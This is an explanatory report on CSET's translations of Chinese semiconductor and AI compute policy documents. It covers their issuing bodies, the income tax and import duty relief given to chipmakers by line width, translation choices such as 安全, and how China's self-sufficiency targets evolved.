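# CSET's translations of Chinese semiconductor and integrated circuit policies

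## What CSET has translated and how to read it

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. Its staff study how new technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), affect national security, and publish free English translations of Chinese government documents. At least thirteen of these documents deal wholly or partly with integrated circuits (chips) or with compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. They include five-year plans, a customs notice, a provincial research programme and a list of technologies that Chinese firms may not freely export.

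The documents are relevant to a dispute over export controls, government rules that forbid certain exports or require a licence for them. The United States limits sales to China of AI chips, the processors that developers use to train and run AI models. Whether those limits slow China down or push it to build its own chip industry depends partly on what the Chinese government was already planning and paying for. CSET's website lists an op-ed in which its researcher Sam Bresnick argues that relaxing the limits would undermine America's long-term technological advantage. This is one reason to distinguish CSET's introductions from the Chinese texts beneath them, though it doesn't make the translations suspect.

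### Who translates, and why

An outside firm, Etcetera Language Group, translates many of the chip documents, and CSET's translation manager, Ben Murphy, edits them. Murphy spent 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency, including as a linguist and analyst, according to his CSET biography. He also maintains the public *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*, which pairs Chinese terms with English ones. Shared vocabulary helps readers follow an idea across documents. For example, the policy term 自主可控, which describes technology that foreign suppliers or governments cannot cut off, is recognisable as both "independent controllability" in a 2021 translation and "independently controllable" in one from 2026.

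Chinese institutions publish some English versions themselves, but these can differ from the Chinese. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *China's Chip Industry Dismayed by Multilateral Export Controls*, compared the two versions of a short statement by the Chinese chip industry's trade association. Two omissions and one mistranslation in the English softened the statement's indignation into something more like stern displeasure. According to ChinaTalk, the association was rallying Chinese companies in the Chinese version and addressing foreign governments and trade bodies in the English one. One statement from a trade body can't show how the state's translators work, but Murphy makes a similar complaint about Xinhua, the state news agency. In a note to CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), he writes that Xinhua's English "glosses over much of the nuance"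 of the original, though he offers no example there.

### Chips in brief

The *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2020), which a Chinese committee wrote and CSET translated, defines an integrated circuit as a circuit with a specific function, made by combining many electronic components through semiconductor processing. It divides the industry into design, manufacturing, testing and packaging, equipment, and materials. Designers work out the circuit, and a factory builds it in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Other plants, or other parts of the same company, test the finished chips and seal them in protective packages.

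The factory needs specialised machines. Lithography tools project the circuit's pattern onto the wafer, deposition tools add material and etching tools remove it. A country can therefore be good at designing chips and still depend on foreign factories to make them, or have its own factories and still depend on foreign machines.

Line width is the size, in nanometres (billionths of a metre), used to name a generation of chipmaking. A smaller line width generally means a more advanced chip, because more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, fit into the same area. A modern chip holds billions of them on about a square centimetre, according to *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) from ITIF, a Washington think tank. ITIF classes chips above 28 nanometres as "legacy", meaning older technology. Chinese officials write line widths into tax and customs rules to decide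 which companies qualify for support.

### Who issued the document

Chinese policy documents differ greatly in what they commit anyone to. The Communist Party's proposals rank highest. The Party's Central Committee adopted its proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, in October 2025. CSET describes it as "highly authoritative" and as a long list of often unrelated priorities, from which China's parliament would draw up a more detailed "outline". The proposal doesn't give companies any tax benefits they can claim.

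Preparation for the 15th Five-Year Plan was long and mostly hidden. Preliminary work began in March 2024, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, FPRI (2026), and parliament approved the plan on 12 March 2026. *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, describes it as a high-level document that guides other policies. English translators kept the word "plan" when the Chinese term changed in 2006 from *jihua* (计划) to *guihua* (规划), a shift from prescription towards guidance, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *What to Expect From China’s New Five-Year Plan*.

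The State Council, China's cabinet, turns priorities into national policy. In 2015 it issued Made in China 2025, a ten-year manufacturing strategy, and told provinces and ministries to "implement it meticulously", in the translation CSET published as *Notice of the State Council on the Publication of Made in China* (2022). In 2020 it issued policies specifically for chips and software, called "the 2020 policies" here, which include tax exemptions. *State Council, Several Policies for Promoting the High Quality Development* (Mok, 2020) gives the issue date as 27 July, and *China stresses high-quality development in integrated circuits and software* (2020), on the government's English site, gov.cn, dates the public release to 4 August. Some translators write "Several Policies" in the title and others "Certain Policies", and "New Period" is sometimes "New Era", so the Chinese document number,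 Guofa [2020] No. 8, is a safer way to identify the document.

Other bodies still have to implement a State Council policy. *China's New Semiconductor Policies*, by the Congressional Research Service, calls the 2020 policies a broad framework. CSET's *Transcript of the National Development and Reform Commission October Press Conference* (2020) records Meng Wei, spokeswoman for the commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, answering a question about failed chip projects. She said that officials had to speed up implementation of the policies and attend to "supporting measures". She also conceded that some regions had launched projects blindly and that companies with no experience, technology or talent had entered the industry. Local officials had followed the national enthusiasm for chips without much understanding of the business.

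Ministries write the rules that companies can use to claim benefits. For example, the import duty notice that CSET (2021) translated waives duties on listed goods for listed kinds of chip company, subject to conditions such as whether Chinese suppliers can make an adequate equivalent.

Rank alone doesn't settle this, however. Two central agencies issued the plan in CSET's *2025-2026 Action Plan for the Stable Growth of the Electronic Information Manufacturing* (2026), but its typical verbs are "promote", "encourage" and "guide". It sets targets for an industry and priorities for officials. Another ministry document, in CSET's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025), falls between the two. The ministry lists 22 compute technologies and invites companies and institutes to apply for support in developing them, though an applicant may receive none.

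Provincial programmes can work the same way. Guangdong's chip research guidelines for 2020, which CSET translated as *Application Guidelines for the “Chips, Software, and Compute” (Chip Category)* (2021), set out 17 project directions under five themes, with support for at most 22 projects lasting three to four years. The province would choose the organisation itself for two of the listed projects. The support is real but covers few projects, so the guidelines are better evidence of what one rich province wanted to fund than of what China as a whole was doing.

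Two items fit the ladder badly. The first is the Made in China 2025 roadmap, which is tempting to quote because it is full of numbers. It came from a committee whose views carry weight because a vice premier led it, but whose role was advisory. USITC (2019), a staff paper from the US International Trade Commission, adds that an updated roadmap came out in 2018, so CSET's excerpt is from the earlier edition. The second item is China's own list of export controls. CSET's *China’s Semiconductor-Related Export Controls* (2023) combines entries from 2008, official changes from 2020 and draft changes from December 2022. It prints the drafts in purple italics because they had no legal force when the translation appeared. Copying an entry into plain text removes that distinction.

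### The chip-related translations

The table is ordered roughly from highest to lowest authority. If a CSET web page gives an exchange-rate date but no translation date, the table uses the exchange-rate date. The two dates match where CSET gives both, as it does for the electronics plan. The dates for the 14th Five-Year Plan come from CSET's *Translation Snapshot Tech Related Chinese National Strategies* (2022), and those for the computing infrastructure plan come from its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023).

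| Document | Issuing body | Chinese date | CSET translation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan | Party Central Committee | 28 October 2025 | 13 February 2026 | Party priorities for 2026–2030 |
| 14th Five-Year Plan | National People's Congress | 12 March 2021 | 12 May 2021 | National development strategy for 2021–2025 |
| Made in China 2025 | State Council | 8 May 2015 | 8 March 2022 | Stronger manufacturing, less reliance on foreign goods |
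| The 2020 policies | State Council | 27 July 2020 | By 18 December 2020 | Framework of support for chip and software companies |
| Import duty notice | Finance, customs and tax authorities | Posted 29 March 2021 | 12 April 2021 | Duty waivers for chipmakers and their suppliers |
| Semiconductor entries of the export catalogue | Central government; draft on the Ministry of Commerce website | 2008, 2020 and draft of December 2022 | 7 September 2023 | Limits on technology leaving China |
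| Computing infrastructure action plan | Group of central bodies | 8 October 2023 | 27 November 2023 | Development of computing infrastructure |
| Computing infrastructure challenge | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | 2025 | 2025 | Call for applications on 22 technologies |
| 2025–2026 electronics plan | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; State Administration of Market Regulation | Released 4 September 2025 | 22 July 2026 | Steady growth and safer supply chains |
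| Press conference on failed chip projects (excerpt) | NDRC | 20 October 2020 | 18 December 2020 | Response to wasteful local investment |
| Made in China 2025 roadmap (excerpt) | Advisory committee on manufacturing | 29 September 2015 | 9 September 2020 | Technical targets for information technology |
| Chip research guidelines | Guangdong science and technology department | 2020 programme | 15 June 2021 | Support for selected research projects |

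*New Chinese Ambitions for Strategic Emerging Industries, Translated*, another CSET translation, covers investment guidance in which officials name critical chips among the core technologies for faster research. CSET's October 2022 list of its most noteworthy translations on technology strategy includes six strategies but omits the State Council's 2014 outline for the chip industry, an important earlier policy. Readers can request missing documents through a form from CSET.

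Even a complete translation may be based on an incomplete Chinese text. The Chinese government's published version of Made in China 2025 is marked as abridged. The 14th Five-Year Plan is labeled an "outline", but CSET explains that the outline is the fullest version China has made public.

### How a translation is built

The electronics plan follows the usual format. It opens with a paragraph by CSET, then lists the title in both languages, the authors, the source, a link to the Chinese text and a link to an archived copy on perma.cc, a service that preserves web pages. Readers can use the archived copy to check the wording even if the ministry later moves or edits its page. An exchange rate, the translation date and the names of the translator and editor come next, followed by the Chinese government's text.

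In its opening paragraph, CSET interprets the plan as an attempt to defend export markets while making supply chains "immune to export controls and other sanctions", and as a call for more vigorous import substitution, the replacement of imported goods with domestic ones. The ministries' own phrases are "domestic goods for domestic use" and "international trade barriers". CSET's reading is fair, since the ministries also want early warning of supply disruptions, but a writer who quotes "import substitution" from this document is quoting CSET, not the ministries. CSET's introductions can also contain mistakes. The introduction to the Party proposal attributes it to the Fifth Plenum, a full meeting of the Central Committee, while the translated text gives the Fourth.

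The translator puts Chinese terms in round brackets after the English where the choice of words matters. Square brackets mark additions, such as the years "[2021-2025]" after the name of a plan. The electronics plan also has nine translator's notes, some of which change how a sentence reads. For example, one defines "large-scale" manufacturers as companies with at least 20 million yuan in annual operating income (about $2.9 million at CSET's exchange rate), a lower threshold than most English readers would expect.

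The first note concerns 安全 (*anquan*), which covers both safety, which CSET defines as protection from accidental harm, and security, protection from deliberate harm. The translator chooses between them case by case. In the electronics plan, the translator uses "safety" for batteries and "security" for supply chains. A passage on solar panels and batteries has "safety, and security policies", where the Chinese probably uses only 安全.

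A fire at a supplier's factory and a foreign government's ban can both stop chip deliveries, and 安全 covers protection against either. Translating it as "security" makes English readers more likely to think of the ban. The context partly supports that reading, because the ministries write in the same section of countering "sudden changes in the external environment", but the word 安全 alone does not. If an analyst counted how often "security" appears in the English to measure how far Beijing sees chips as a national security matter, the count would reflect the translator's choices as well as the ministries'.

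### How long the English takes

The ministries released the electronics plan on 4 September 2025, and CSET's translation is dated 22 July 2026, ten and a half months later. By then, just over five months remained of the two-year period the plan covers. CSET took two weeks to translate the import duty notice.

Length doesn't explain the difference. The duty notice is short, but the 14th Five-Year Plan is far longer than the electronics plan and took two months. The computing infrastructure plan took seven weeks and the Party proposal three and a half months. CSET may have put the documents it judged most important first, though it gives no reason on these pages. The oldest items were delayed because CSET opened only in 2019 and had a backlog. It translated the Made in China 2025 roadmap eighteen months before the strategy itself, which appeared in English in March 2022, after its 2020 milestones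 had passed.

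## How the 2020 policies and the 2021 duty rules support chipmakers

The 2020 policies contain 40 articles. China Electronics News (2020), a Chinese trade newspaper, printed the full text three days after their release, along with reactions from the industry. The State Council arranged the measures under eight headings: tax, investment and financing, research, imports and exports, talent, intellectual property, market application and international cooperation. Nearly all the figures a company could use in a budget are under the tax heading.

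### The seven areas other than tax

On financing, the State Council tells officials to speed up reviews of stock market listings and encourages local governments to share lenders' risk on loans to chip companies. Companies can pledge patents, shares or unpaid invoices as security. The council also wants full use of existing state investment funds, which would include the Big Fund, a state-backed investor in chip companies. But its first instruction on financing is to prevent "low-level duplicate construction". Less than three months later, the NDRC had to answer questions about failed chip projects.

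The council calls for a "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制) for research, in which the state concentrates resources on a few core technologies. In this policy, they include high-end chips, chipmaking equipment, materials and design software. The council says ministries should fund the work through existing programmes, but gives no amounts.

The trade measures are smaller. Key design companies can bring in test equipment and prototypes temporarily, and banks and insurers may back software exports. The Congressional Research Service thinks the export promotion could violate World Trade Organization (WTO) subsidy rules. Under the talent provisions, universities should expand their chip courses, and approved companies that invest in vocational education can deduct 30% of the investment from the education surcharges they owe that year. The intellectual property articles cover registration of chip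 layouts and heavier penalties for infringement.

No article on market application obliges anyone to buy Chinese chips. The State Council asks officials to promote innovative products, support industrial clusters and enforce competition law. Under international cooperation, it encourages foreign companies to open research centres in China and Chinese companies to open them abroad. The council's chip policies of 2000 and 2011 had no such support, according to Yicai Global's *China brings out policies to boost chips software*.

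Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor and vice-chair of the chip industry's trade association, welcomed the policies but told China Electronics News that they worked mainly through tax. He found that they addressed investment in innovation only in general terms. He also complained that earlier policies had taken a long time to reach companies.

### Income tax by line width

China's standard corporate income tax rate is 25%. The State Council offers chip factories three levels of relief, and the smaller the line width, the longer the relief lasts. The last column below shows the tax saved by a plant that makes a taxable profit of 1 billion yuan a year for ten years.

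| Line width | Required operating period | No tax | Half rate (12.5%) | Saving over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm or below | 15 years or more | Years 1–10 | None | 2.5 billion yuan |
| 65 nm or below | 15 years or more | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 | 1.875 billion yuan |
| 130 nm or below | 10 years or more | Years 1–2 | Years 3–5 | 0.875 billion yuan |

Without relief, the plant would owe 250 million yuan a year, or 2.5 billion over the decade (about $385 million at the exchange rate in CSET's translation of the duty notice). At 28 nanometres, it owes nothing over the decade. At 65 nanometres, it saves 250 million yuan a year for the first five years and 125 million a year for the next five. At 130 nanometres, it saves a total of 500 million yuan in its two exempt years and 375 million in its three half-rate years, then pays full tax.

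The Congressional Research Service's summary table omits the middle tier's half-rate years, so a reader relying on it would estimate that plant's saving at 1.25 billion yuan, which is a third too low.

The example assumes a profit from the first year, which new chip plants may not make. A company's relief starts in its first profitable year, so early losses don't use it up. If the company claims for a single project instead, the relief starts in the tax year when the project first earns production income, even if it makes a loss. Suppose a 130-nanometre project loses money for three years after its first sale and then earns a profit of 1 billion yuan a year. By then it has used both exempt years and one of its three half-rate years. The two remaining half-rate years save it 250 million yuan in total, compared with 875 million if it had earned that profit from the start, leaving aside any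 losses it carries forward. The implementing rules, *关于促进集成电路产业和软件产业高质量发展企业所得税政策的公告* (China's Ministry of Finance, 2020), also require separate accounts for such a project.

Only the top tier of the 2020 tax breaks was really new. The Chinese Ministry of Finance's *关于集成电路生产企业有关企业所得税政策问题的通知* (2018) had already offered new plants below 65 nanometres five years of income tax exemption followed by five at half rate, and those below 130 nanometres two years of exemption followed by three at half rate. A new plant costing more than 15 billion yuan could also get the five-plus-five deal whatever its line width, but the State Council dropped that route in 2020. The five-plus-five threshold was lower in 2011, when, according to China Electronics News' *国家政策利好 产业发展提速* (2020), a plant needed either a line width below 250 nanometres or an investment above 8 billion yuan.

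The income tax rules alone don't reward a chipmaker for going below 28 nanometres, because a plant working at 7 nanometres gets the same ten years of tax relief as one at 28. Sheng Linghai, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said in 2020 that only SMIC and Hua Hong among Chinese foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) could manage even 28 nanometres. Zhang and Pan's *China unveils major tax incentive policy to encourage innovation in domestic semiconductor* quotes him as calling the help "not necessarily huge", since most Chinese foundries earned most of their revenue at 55 nanometres and above.

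### What the 15-year operating period means

In the same article, Zhang and Pan describe the top exemption as open to companies and projects "that have operated for more than 15 years". On that reading, anyone opening a plant in 2020 would have to wait until 2035 for the exemption. The Chinese government's English summary on gov.cn uses "an operating period of more than 15 years", which is closer to the Chinese (经营期在15年以上) but still doesn't make clear whether the 15 years must already have passed.

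A project can qualify for the exemption before it has operated for 15 years. The ten exempt years begin with the project's first production income, so if it had to wait 15 years to qualify, they would run out before it could claim any of them.

The Ministry of Finance's 2018 circular supports the same reading, because it uses the same phrase for plants that investors set up after 1 January 2018, which could not yet have operated for 15 years. Xinhua's *China cuts tax rates for chipmakers* (2018) describes the beneficiaries as businesses "established after Jan 1". China's National Development and Reform Commission lists the current conditions for applicants in its annual notice, *关于做好2026年享受税收优惠政策的集成电路企业或项目、软件企业清单制定工作的通知* (2026), and none of them concerns years already operated.

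The phrase must therefore refer to how long the business is set up to run. How a company proves this is less clear, but the obvious evidence would be its registered business term (营业期限), which has a box on the form for reporting company changes. The 2020 income tax rules don't define the operating period or specify whether a plant that closes after eight years must repay anything.

### Who gets on the list

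As well as having a small enough line width, a chipmaker must apply every year to join a list drawn up by China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and other central agencies. At least 30% of its staff must have a bachelor's degree, and at least 20% must work in research and development, or 15% if it makes chips on wafers of eight inches or less. It must spend at least 2% of revenue on research and earn at least 60% of its income from making chips. The 2026 notice sets the same conditions as the first one, the NDRC's *关于做好享受税收优惠政策的集成电路企业或项目、软件企业清单制定工作有关要求的通知* (2021).

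Companies elsewhere in the supply chain do not have to meet a line width requirement for income tax breaks. Qualifying companies in chip design, equipment, materials, packaging and testing pay no income tax for two years and half the rate for the next three. A representative of Huada Semiconductor told China Electronics News that the 2000 and 2011 policies had barely addressed equipment, materials, packaging and testing, although the industry had asked for help in those areas.

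"Key" design companies pay no income tax for five years and 10% afterwards. With the same profit of 1 billion yuan a year, such a company would save 2 billion yuan over the decade, more than the 65-nanometre plant would. To qualify, a company normally needs 500 million yuan in design revenue and 30 million in taxable profit, but in priority fields it needs only 30 million and 3.5 million. The first of these fields includes high-performance processors, and AI chips would fit there, though the notices don't name them. The notices set no condition on where the chips are made, so a Chinese designer that uses a foreign factory can qualify.

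Some English accounts of the conditions are based on drafts. The Congressional Research Service's report of 20 April 2021 gives ten patents as the minimum for equipment companies. The final rules, which the industry ministry and three other agencies signed two days later, require five.

### The 2021 import duty notice

Duty relief cuts a company's costs from the first shipment, whereas income tax relief helps only once the company has profits. CSET translated the import duty notice from China's Ministry of Finance, *关于支持集成电路产业和软件产业发展进口税收政策的通知* (2021). The notice applies from 27 July 2020 to the end of 2030, and companies could reclaim duty paid since the start date.

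| Item | Who can import | Duty-free goods | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makers of logic and memory chips at 65 nm or below; specialty chipmakers at 250 nm or below | Materials, consumables, cleanroom building materials and systems, spare parts for equipment | No adequate Chinese-made equivalent |
| 2 | Makers of compound chips at 500 nm or below; advanced packaging and testing companies | Materials and consumables | Same |
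| 3 | Makers of key inputs, such as photoresists, masks, polishing fluids and large silicon wafers | Materials and consumables | Same |
| 4 | Makers of photoresists, masks and large silicon wafers | Cleanroom building materials and systems, spare parts for equipment | Same |
| 5 | Companies in items 1 and 2; key design and software companies | Equipment, with the software and parts that come with it | Absent from three exclusion catalogues |

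Logic chips process data and memory chips store it. Specialty chips include power, radio and image-sensing chips, which don't need the smallest line widths. Compound chips use semiconductors made of more than one element. Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, and a mask carries the circuit pattern.

CSET's English differs from the Chinese in a few places. CSET gives the line-width limits as "less than 0.25 microns" for specialty chips and "less than 0.5 microns" for compound semiconductors. The Chinese text marks its first limit, 65 nanometres, as inclusive and adds "same below", so plants at exactly 0.25 or 0.5 microns also qualify. CSET describes design companies as "state-supported", but the Chinese term means that the state "encourages" them (国家鼓励), which doesn't imply that they receive state money. CSET also includes goods for "research, development, and applications",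 while the Chinese text lists only research and development.

Goods in the first four items qualify for duty-free import if Chinese producers can't make them or if the Chinese version doesn't meet requirements. Under the administrative rules in *关于支持集成电路产业和软件产业发展进口税收政策管理办法的通知* (2021), from China's Ministry of Finance, the industry ministry leads other agencies in drawing up a list of the goods that qualify.

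If no Chinese company can make a particular photoresist, officials can put it on the list so that chipmakers can import it duty-free. It can stay on the list even after a Chinese supplier produces a version that works in the laboratory, if that version spoils too many wafers in the factory. Once the Chinese version is good enough, officials should remove the imported one from the list, and chipmakers who keep buying it pay duty. Under items 3 and 4, the Chinese supplier can import its own ingredients and spare parts duty-free, so the rules also help it develop the product that would end the chipmakers' waiver.

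The rules set no timetable for revising the list and no measure of adequate performance. Chipmakers have reason to report that a domestic product isn't ready, while its supplier has reason to report the opposite. The administrative rules contain no guidance on how officials should choose between these reports.

### Why equipment has its own rule

The first four items of the 2021 duty rules waive duties only on goods that Chinese industry can't supply at acceptable quality. CSET's introduction describes all the waivers this way, but item 5 exempts equipment unless it appears in one of three catalogues of ineligible goods: one for domestic investment projects, one for foreign-funded projects and one for major technical equipment. Customs officers apply all three catalogues, in the versions in force when the equipment arrives.

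Chipmakers pay duty on a new foreign material until officials add it to a list of exempt goods, but they can import a new foreign machine duty-free until officials add it to a catalogue of equipment that isn't exempt. Until then, a Chinese toolmaker with a competing machine gets no tariff protection. This suits a country that still needs foreign machines, though a duty waiver doesn't help when a foreign government blocks the export.

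Builders of major projects can also delay value-added tax (VAT) on imported equipment. They pay nothing in the first year after the first machine arrives, then 20% of the total in each of the next five years. This leaves them with more cash while they equip the plant. A logic or memory plant at 65 nanometres or below counts as major if its fixed investment exceeds 8 billion yuan and its planned output exceeds 10,000 twelve-inch wafers a month.

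### Tax changes since 2023

In September 2023 the Ministry of Finance and three other agencies raised the research deduction for chip companies for 2023 to 2027. A company that spends 100 million yuan on research can subtract that amount plus another 120%, or 220 million yuan in total, from its taxable profit. At the 25% tax rate, the extra 120 million saves 30 million yuan in tax. At half that rate it saves 15 million, and a plant in its tax-exempt years gains nothing immediately because it has no tax to reduce.

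The second change in 2023 was an extra VAT credit. Companies normally subtract the VAT they pay on purchases from the VAT they owe on sales, and the credit lets chip companies subtract more than they paid. A loss-making company can use it if it owes VAT. The line width limit for logic chips is 130 nanometres, looser than the 65 in the duty notice, according to the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *享受增值税加计抵减政策的集成电路企业条件*. The credit was still running in 2025, when companies already on the list had to apply again under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *关于开展2025年度享受增值税加计抵减政策的集成电路企业清单制定工作的通知* (2025).

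The 2026 application notice keeps the three income tax tiers, although the State Council had allowed for adjusting them as technology advanced. Key design companies must now spend 7% of revenue on research, up from 6% in 2021. AI software has moved from a broader "emerging technology" group into its own category, which includes large models. An AI software developer now needs 50 million yuan in software revenue and has no minimum profit requirement, whereas in 2021 it needed 100 million yuan in revenue and 5 million in taxable profit.

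At a press conference in May 2026, NDRC official Li Chao said that year's list was generally consistent with earlier ones and credited the incentives with driving the industry's growth. Chip industry sales passed 1.7 trillion yuan in 2025, up more than 19%, according to his figures in GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026). These figures don't measure how much of that growth came from tax relief.

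### Do the rules favour domestic companies?

The Congressional Research Service says China may be breaking its WTO obligations by waiving duties only on products it can't make while also helping domestic companies replace those imports. The service also sees pressure to transfer technology, because a company must hold patents through a legally separate business in China to qualify for some benefits. This requirement may conflict with the US–China trade deal of January 2020.

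Article 38 of the 2020 policies opens them to qualifying companies established in China "regardless of ownership". Ma (2020), in *Govt unveils policies to bolster chip industry*, reports that this includes foreign enterprises. In 2024, the Guangdong Department of Industry and Information Technology told cities to make sure that companies of every ownership type knew about the VAT credit (*关于做好2024年享受增值税加计抵减政策的集成电路企业清单制定工作的通知*). The NDRC's form for company changes has a box for wholly foreign-owned firms. The Congressional Research Service accepts that the measures appear to widen access to Chinese state funding for foreign companies that meet the criteria.

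A Japanese-owned chip plant in China can import photoresist duty-free on the same terms as a Chinese-owned one. This answers a complaint about ownership, but much of the American objection is about location. A Japanese company that makes photoresist in Japan can lose its duty-free sales to both plants once someone makes an adequate version in China. It could avoid this by moving production to China, which is the kind of transfer that worries the Congressional Research Service.

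The technology transfer complaint is stronger for some benefits than for others. Chipmakers must have their own intellectual property to get the income tax exemption, and key design companies need at least eight patents or similar rights. A chip plant doesn't need patents or research spending to qualify for duty relief. It must be registered in mainland China, be able to make the product and have had no serious safety, quality or environmental incident that year. It must also fit state planning and industrial policy, which is broad enough for officials to reject a company that meets every other condition. The 2026 notice doesn't name beneficiaries, and applicants log in to the NDRC's system to see whether they are on the list, so the published rules don't show how many foreign-owned plants receive the relief.

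## What the documents say about self-sufficiency in chips and AI compute

The tax and duty rules make it cheaper to produce chips in China, but they set no target for how much of its own demand the country should meet. The State Council published the most often quoted target, 70% by 2025, for a different group of products.

### Where the 70% comes from

In *Made in China 2025* (2015), the State Council said that China's key technologies and high-end equipment were "highly dependent on foreign countries". To reduce this dependence, it aimed to source 40% of "core basic components and key basic materials" domestically by 2020 and 70% by 2025. The council was writing about manufacturing as a whole, and the same passage mentions aerospace, rail, construction machinery and household appliances. It didn't list the components, which might include some chips but also bearings and gears. The strategy's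 table of twelve indicators, from patents to water use, includes none about chips.

The chip figures come from a roadmap that an advisory committee wrote later in 2015. In CSET's translation, the committee expects Chinese chip output to reach $48.3 billion in 2015, or 41% of domestic demand, then 49% in 2020 and 75% in 2030. It gives no percentage for 2025, but if output and demand both grew at steady rates between 2020 and 2030, the figure would be about 61%. The committee also set goals for half of the machines used in 90-to-32-nanometre chip production to be Chinese-made, and later half of those used in 20-to-14-nanometre production.

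The South China Morning Post reported a forecast by Li Yizhong, a former industry minister, that domestic production would supply 40% of key components by 2020 and 75% by 2025, up from about a third. Li also pointed out that China had spent about $320 billion on imported chips in 2018, more than on crude oil. A reader could easily mistake his forecast for key components for a set of chip targets. His 2025 figure is five points higher than the State Council's.

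In August 2020 the claim appeared in a form explicitly about chips. Chen (2020), in *Self-sufficiency rate of China's chip industry to reach 70%*, wrote on China Daily's website that State Council "statistics" showed an aim of raising chip self-sufficiency from 30% in 2019 to 70%. Chen gave no target year, though the claim also circulated with 2025 as the deadline. The article opens with the 2020 policies, which the government had released about two weeks earlier, but the 70% target isn't in them. Their percentages are tax rates and deductions, and they set no market share for Chinese chips. Chen names no document, but my best guess is that a journalist took the figure from Made in China 2025.

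### Priorities without percentages

Guangdong's 2020 research guidelines set goals for chip technology but no target for market share, so a project could succeed while selling very few chips. The projects covered chip design software, manufacturing processes, packaging that combines different kinds of chip, equipment and parts, and the industry's "innovation ecosystem". Officials wanted to improve the "independent controllability" of core chip technology and bring the intellectual property under Chinese ownership. In its introduction, CSET describes the ambition as reaching the leading level in China and, in some cases, the global cutting edge.

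The national plan that followed in March 2021 is similar. The *Outline of the People's Republic of China 14th Five-Year Plan* (2021), from China's National People's Congress, calls for "dedicated chips" for AI. For the chip industry more broadly, it lists design tools, key equipment, high-purity materials, advanced manufacturing processes and better memory, as well as silicon carbide and gallium nitride, which are used in chips that handle high voltages. Two of the plan's twenty main indicators, listed under security, measure the capacity to produce grain and energy, but none measures the capacity to produce chips.

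By October 2025 the language was more urgent. In CSET's translation of the proposal for the next plan, the Party's Central Committee calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in six fields, listing integrated circuits first. The breakthroughs should come "across the entire chain", which for chips would include software, machines and materials as well as factories. The committee also wants the government to buy more products based on Chinese innovation. For AI, it asks for an efficient supply of compute and a nationwide computing network.

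China's parliament kept these priorities in the final *15th Five-Year Plan* of March 2026. An English version not produced by CSET uses "unconventional measures" instead of "extraordinary measures". The plan calls for refining older manufacturing processes, improving advanced ones, and developing high-performance processors and high-density memory. A separate box on AI calls for "high-performance AI chips" and the basic software to run them. Again, none of the twenty main indicators covers chips. Chinese planners still set self-sufficiency rates for other goods, such as seeds, for which the Congressional Research Service lists an 85% goal among the plan's priorities.

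Paul Triolo of the Asia Society offers one explanation in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan. He thinks Beijing has become less interested in a single headline target for chips and more interested in a domestic system that joins chips, software, data and applications. Another, simpler reason may be that foreign governments could object to a published percentage and officials could fail to meet it.

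The computing network could reduce the number of chips China needs. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the same forum that it would pool compute nationally and send work to underused data centres. She cites a Chinese state-backed think tank's estimate that cloud utilisation is about 28% in China, against roughly 60% in the United States. Many state companies and agencies compete for the same scarce AI chips to run their own small data centres, which use the chips less efficiently than a large cloud company would. Schaefer regards advanced chipmaking as an engineering problem and thinks the state can do little more to speed it up, but it can reorganise data centres directly. If she is right, better scheduling of computing work may achieve more than the "extraordinary measures".

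### The electronics plan for 2025 and 2026

The two agencies' electronics plan sets several numerical targets, but none is a self-sufficiency rate for chips. In CSET's translation, the agencies expect value added at larger electronics manufacturers to grow by about 7% a year and revenue in the wider industry by more than 5%. They want five provinces to have electronics revenue above 1 trillion yuan each, and the server industry to be worth more than 400 billion yuan (about $59 billion) by 2026. They also set a target for televisions of 75 inches and above.

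The server target doesn't measure self-sufficiency in AI chips. If a Chinese company puts 700,000 yuan of imported AI chips into a server and sells it for 1 million yuan, the whole million counts as server sales, although most of the value came from abroad. The 2015 roadmap was stricter on this point. It called for servers with Chinese-made central processors (CPUs) to take more than 30% of the domestic market by 2025, and for Chinese-made servers of all kinds to take more than 80%. But the 30% goal covered only general-purpose processors, so a server could count toward it and still depend on foreign AI chips.

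The agencies tell officials to promote "domestic goods for domestic use" (国货国用) "unswervingly", but they attach no quota or purchasing rule. Elsewhere in the plan, they promise foreign-invested companies equal treatment in government procurement. The agencies don't define "domestic goods". The two policies are compatible if the term covers anything made in China, whoever owns the factory, but they conflict if local officials take it to mean Chinese brands.

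The agencies' most practical measure for AI compute is "adaptability testing between AI chips and large models", because a faster chip is of limited use to a developer whose model won't run on it. Developers can't always move a model from one company's chips to another's, since some of the software that divides up the calculations and manages memory is specific to the chip. The model may run slowly, give slightly different results or fail on the new hardware. Testing can find these problems before a customer commits to a Chinese chip. The agencies also ask for breakthroughs in CPUs and high-performance AI servers, and for computing frameworks that work across several kinds of chip so that developers have less code to rewrite.

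The agencies also call for RISC-V research, technical standards, applications and international cooperation. RISC-V is an open instruction set, a published list of the basic commands that a processor understands. Intel and Arm control the more common instruction sets, but any company can design a processor around RISC-V without buying a licence for the instruction set itself. This removes one possible point of foreign control, though a company still needs design software and a factory to produce a chip.

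In the electronics plan, the agencies ask officials to give "full play" to the guiding role of the Big Fund, formally the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, but they don't name a sum or a company. The fund can support chip companies that can't yet benefit from tax exemptions on profits because they have none. In 2015, the roadmap committee suggested that the state enlarge its chip funds or add second and third phases, and the government launched those phases in 2019 and 2024.

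### Why Chinese companies bought foreign parts

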